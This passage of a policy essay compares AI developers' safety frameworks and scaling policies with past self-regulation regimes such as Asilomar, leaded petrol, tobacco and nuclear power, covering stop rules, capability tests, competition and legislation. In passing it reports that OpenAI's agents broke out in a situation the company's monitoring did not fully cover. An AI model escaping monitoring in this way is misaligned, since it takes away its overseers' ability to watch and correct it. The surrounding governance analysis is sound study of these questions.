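Asilomar also succeeded partly because outsiders took part. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the biologists' self-policing "a small part of a much larger process". The Cambridge review board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. Paul Berg saw another difference from AI. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, he pointed out that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies.

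Hubinger's plan has only partly come true. In early 2025 a commenter on his post saw no likely way for even 80% of companies to have a reasonable policy in time. In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, a participant, apparently Hubinger, wrote that the case for the policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought "extremely unlikely to happen". Some governments now require developers to have frameworks, but their laws don't include a binding duty to stop, which mattered most to Hubinger.

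### Matching the features

The table applies the columns used for the earlier regimes to AI frameworks as they stood in late 2026. As before, each entry is a judgement.

| Feature | AI frameworks | Nearest earlier match |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | The developers | Recombinant DNA |
| Who could say no, and did | Company leaders; nobody outside | Low-tar cigarettes |
| Stop rule | Each company's own, and revisable | Ethyl's and DuPont's promises |
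| What the limit covers | Each model | Early reactors |
| Measure of harm | Proxy (tests of a model's abilities) | The list of credible reactor accidents |
| Burden of proof | Developers, who also judge the proof | Early reactors, under a lenient judge |
| Rules over time | Promises to stop loosened; monitoring and reporting tightened | High-containment laboratories |
| Who pays for accidents | Untested | Recombinant DNA |

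In nearly every row, the AI frameworks match a regime under which the activity grew, but some rows matter more than others. The frameworks lack the three features that were historically most closely tied to restraint: an overall limit, an outsider who could refuse permission, and a demanding standard of proof applied by someone independent.

Miotti's proposal would supply the first two. He wants governments to ban training any model with more than a trillion trillion calculations, except inside a single international research institute. That is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The limit applies to each model, so companies could still train any number of smaller ones. But like the American limit on lead per gallon after 1985, it is low enough to end most of the activity it targets.

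The frameworks also largely leave out how many people use a model. Stilgoe observes that Facebook posed very different risks in a Harvard dormitory than with billions of users. A company can comply fully with its framework while its product spreads to every school and office, because the thresholds don't cover harm from that spread.

A company that dislikes the result of a capability test can influence it, much as cigarette makers influenced the readings of the tar machine. It can test half-heartedly, which is why Hubinger wanted outside auditors. It can also hesitate to admit what the tests imply. According to GovAI, Anthropic said its own policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold reached only after it had removed the duty to stop. OpenAI is a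 partial counterexample. It classified Astra as Critical while its own rule still required a halt, but it cleared Astra's safeguards in the same announcement.

In other ways, capability tests are more like the AEC's list of credible accidents, which left out the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's agents likewise broke out in a situation that the company's monitoring did not fully cover.

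A rule can be good even if its authors can change it. At Asilomar, Berg et al. expected scientists to re-examine how they matched hazards to containment "from time to time", especially as containment improved (*Summary Statement*). But the NIH relaxed its rules after learning more about the hazard, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without having learned that AI was safer. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

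The change angered people who had taken the promise literally. One participant in the discussion of the rewrite said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He argued that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky's side replied that a completely new kind of risk management was always going to change dramatically, and that his earlier writing had described escape clauses in case a less careful competitor pulled ahead. Both points are fair. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi treats the episode as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

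Scientists at Asilomar had also made a public show of restraint. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes them as narrating their "self-imposed" restraint before anyone could impose it from outside. Like a promise, such a statement can bind the people who make it only if somebody can hold them to it. The NIH, which paid for the research, could do so.

**Competition.** DuPont's position in 1986 is the closest match to Anthropic's in 2026. Both companies feared strict rules that would not bind their competitors, and both asked for rules that would bind everyone. DuPont got a treaty that worked, but it expected to sell the replacement for CFCs at a higher profit, and no AI developer has an equivalent product. If governments capped the most powerful models, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose the product they are competing to sell.

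The frameworks have moved furthest from the permissive regimes in their use of law and outside evaluators. California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework, and METR has examined Anthropic's private data. The nearest match is the EPA's arrangement with self-policing firms, which worked better where inspectors visited often. California's law does not provide for inspectors. Under EU law, officials can evaluate a model themselves and, if necessary, demand its withdrawal, but they do not seem to have used that power against a frontier model.

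### Limits of the analogy

Unlike tobacco companies, which denied for decades that their product killed people, AI companies say openly that theirs might. In 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. This candour makes it harder to accuse the companies of lulling the public, though critics say it has limits. A commenter on Leahy's post recalled that when a senator asked Altman about his warnings of superhuman AI in May 2023, Altman talked about jobs until another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

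A regime can admit that a technology is dangerous and still enable its growth. After the AEC published its grim accident estimate in 1957, Congress insured the nuclear industry. An industry that says its product could be catastrophic and that it has a plan may seem more trustworthy than one that denies the danger.

The halts of 2026 also required sacrifices, such as delayed models and extra computing, that cigarette companies did not match over light cigarettes. However, Ethyl gave up about a year of sales in the 1920s, then sold leaded petrol for decades. Such a sacrifice shows that a company takes a danger seriously, but it is little help in predicting whether the activity will be smaller in ten years.

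Defenders of frameworks also have to contend with the possibility that an AI accident might not stay in one place. Governments at Bletchley heard that nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous abilities once its developer has released it openly. Thieves could copy a stolen model just as freely. Containment has worked well enough for recombinant DNA and Ebola, where a leak was unlikely to cause widespread harm. The most dangerous models may be more like engineered influenza and mirror bacteria, and many scientists concluded that nobody should do that work at all. However, the break-in at Hugging Face was small enough to learn from, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards.

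Scholars have mostly compared AI with nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear age and groups them by subject: the early years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many of the works propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Critics answer that inspectors can find uranium far more easily than software, that private companies lead AI while governments led early nuclear work, and that no event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed Hiroshima for nuclear weapons.

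Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and draws attention to past failures. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance. Such proposals also show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious controls. But one case cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and Hatz reports that several of the scholars she reviewed warn about this.

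None of her four subject groups covers whether safety rules helped nuclear power spread. She calls the works on domestic regulation "quite optimistic". They recommend a strong regulator, incident reports, and proof of safety in advance. One examines nuclear liability law, with its caps and government backing, as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. Those provisions encouraged building in 1957, so copying them for AI would probably encourage it too.

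### Investment, release and law

The charge that frameworks enabled AI's growth combines three claims: that they attracted investment, that they made it easier to release powerful models, and that they displaced stricter laws.

The evidence that frameworks encouraged investment is the weakest. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous and eight months before any company had published a framework. Amazon agreed to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic six days after Anthropic published its policy, but the two companies must have been negotiating before then. Nobody seems to have asked investors whether frameworks influenced them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues for regulation on the grounds that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. If he is right, frameworks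 could also speed up AI, as the Cambridge ordinance did for biotechnology, but much of the research behind such claims is about environmental rules.

Frameworks may have made releases easier to defend. When OpenAI released Astra, it could point to a procedure that the model had passed, which a company without a framework could not have done. But a company without a framework would also have had no rule that could delay the release, and OpenAI had no framework when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2026, the known effect of frameworks on release timing was to delay releases.

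The claim about displaced law has the most evidence, both for and against. At Bletchley, the chair's summary of the discussion on scaling praised the companies for "making significant progress" on their policies, but said these were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for regulation, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in another session discussed a possible pause in some frontier development. So officials did not, at least on paper, treat the policies as a substitute for law. Campaigners who wanted an outright pause kept asking governments to limit the computing power used for training, but no government has adopted such a limit.

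California offers a closer test. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm from their largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. As the critics' argument predicts, a milder law took the place of a stricter bill. But Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, not that the companies' own rules had made it unnecessary. The vetoed bill also required written safety protocols much like the frameworks, which suggests that the frameworks helped shape the stricter proposal too, as Christiano had hoped.

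Frameworks may have displaced other safety work rather than legislation. One participant in the debate over Anthropic's rewrite guessed that about 60% of the people and money in AI safety had gone into plans built on tests and conditional commitments. He would have preferred to warn governments directly that progress was too fast. Others thought he was exaggerating. A defender of the policies replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, so a campaign for it would have achieved even less. Both sides were relying on impressions.

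Abiri's main argument is a rival explanation for weak law. He thinks many governments have accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake the United States by 2030. A technology can also spread without reassuring rules. American courts refused polygraph evidence from the 1920s on, yet by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers.

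In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have ruled out SB 53, but the Senate removed the measure. Supporters argued that without it the United States would lose the race to China, an argument that did not depend on any company having published a framework.
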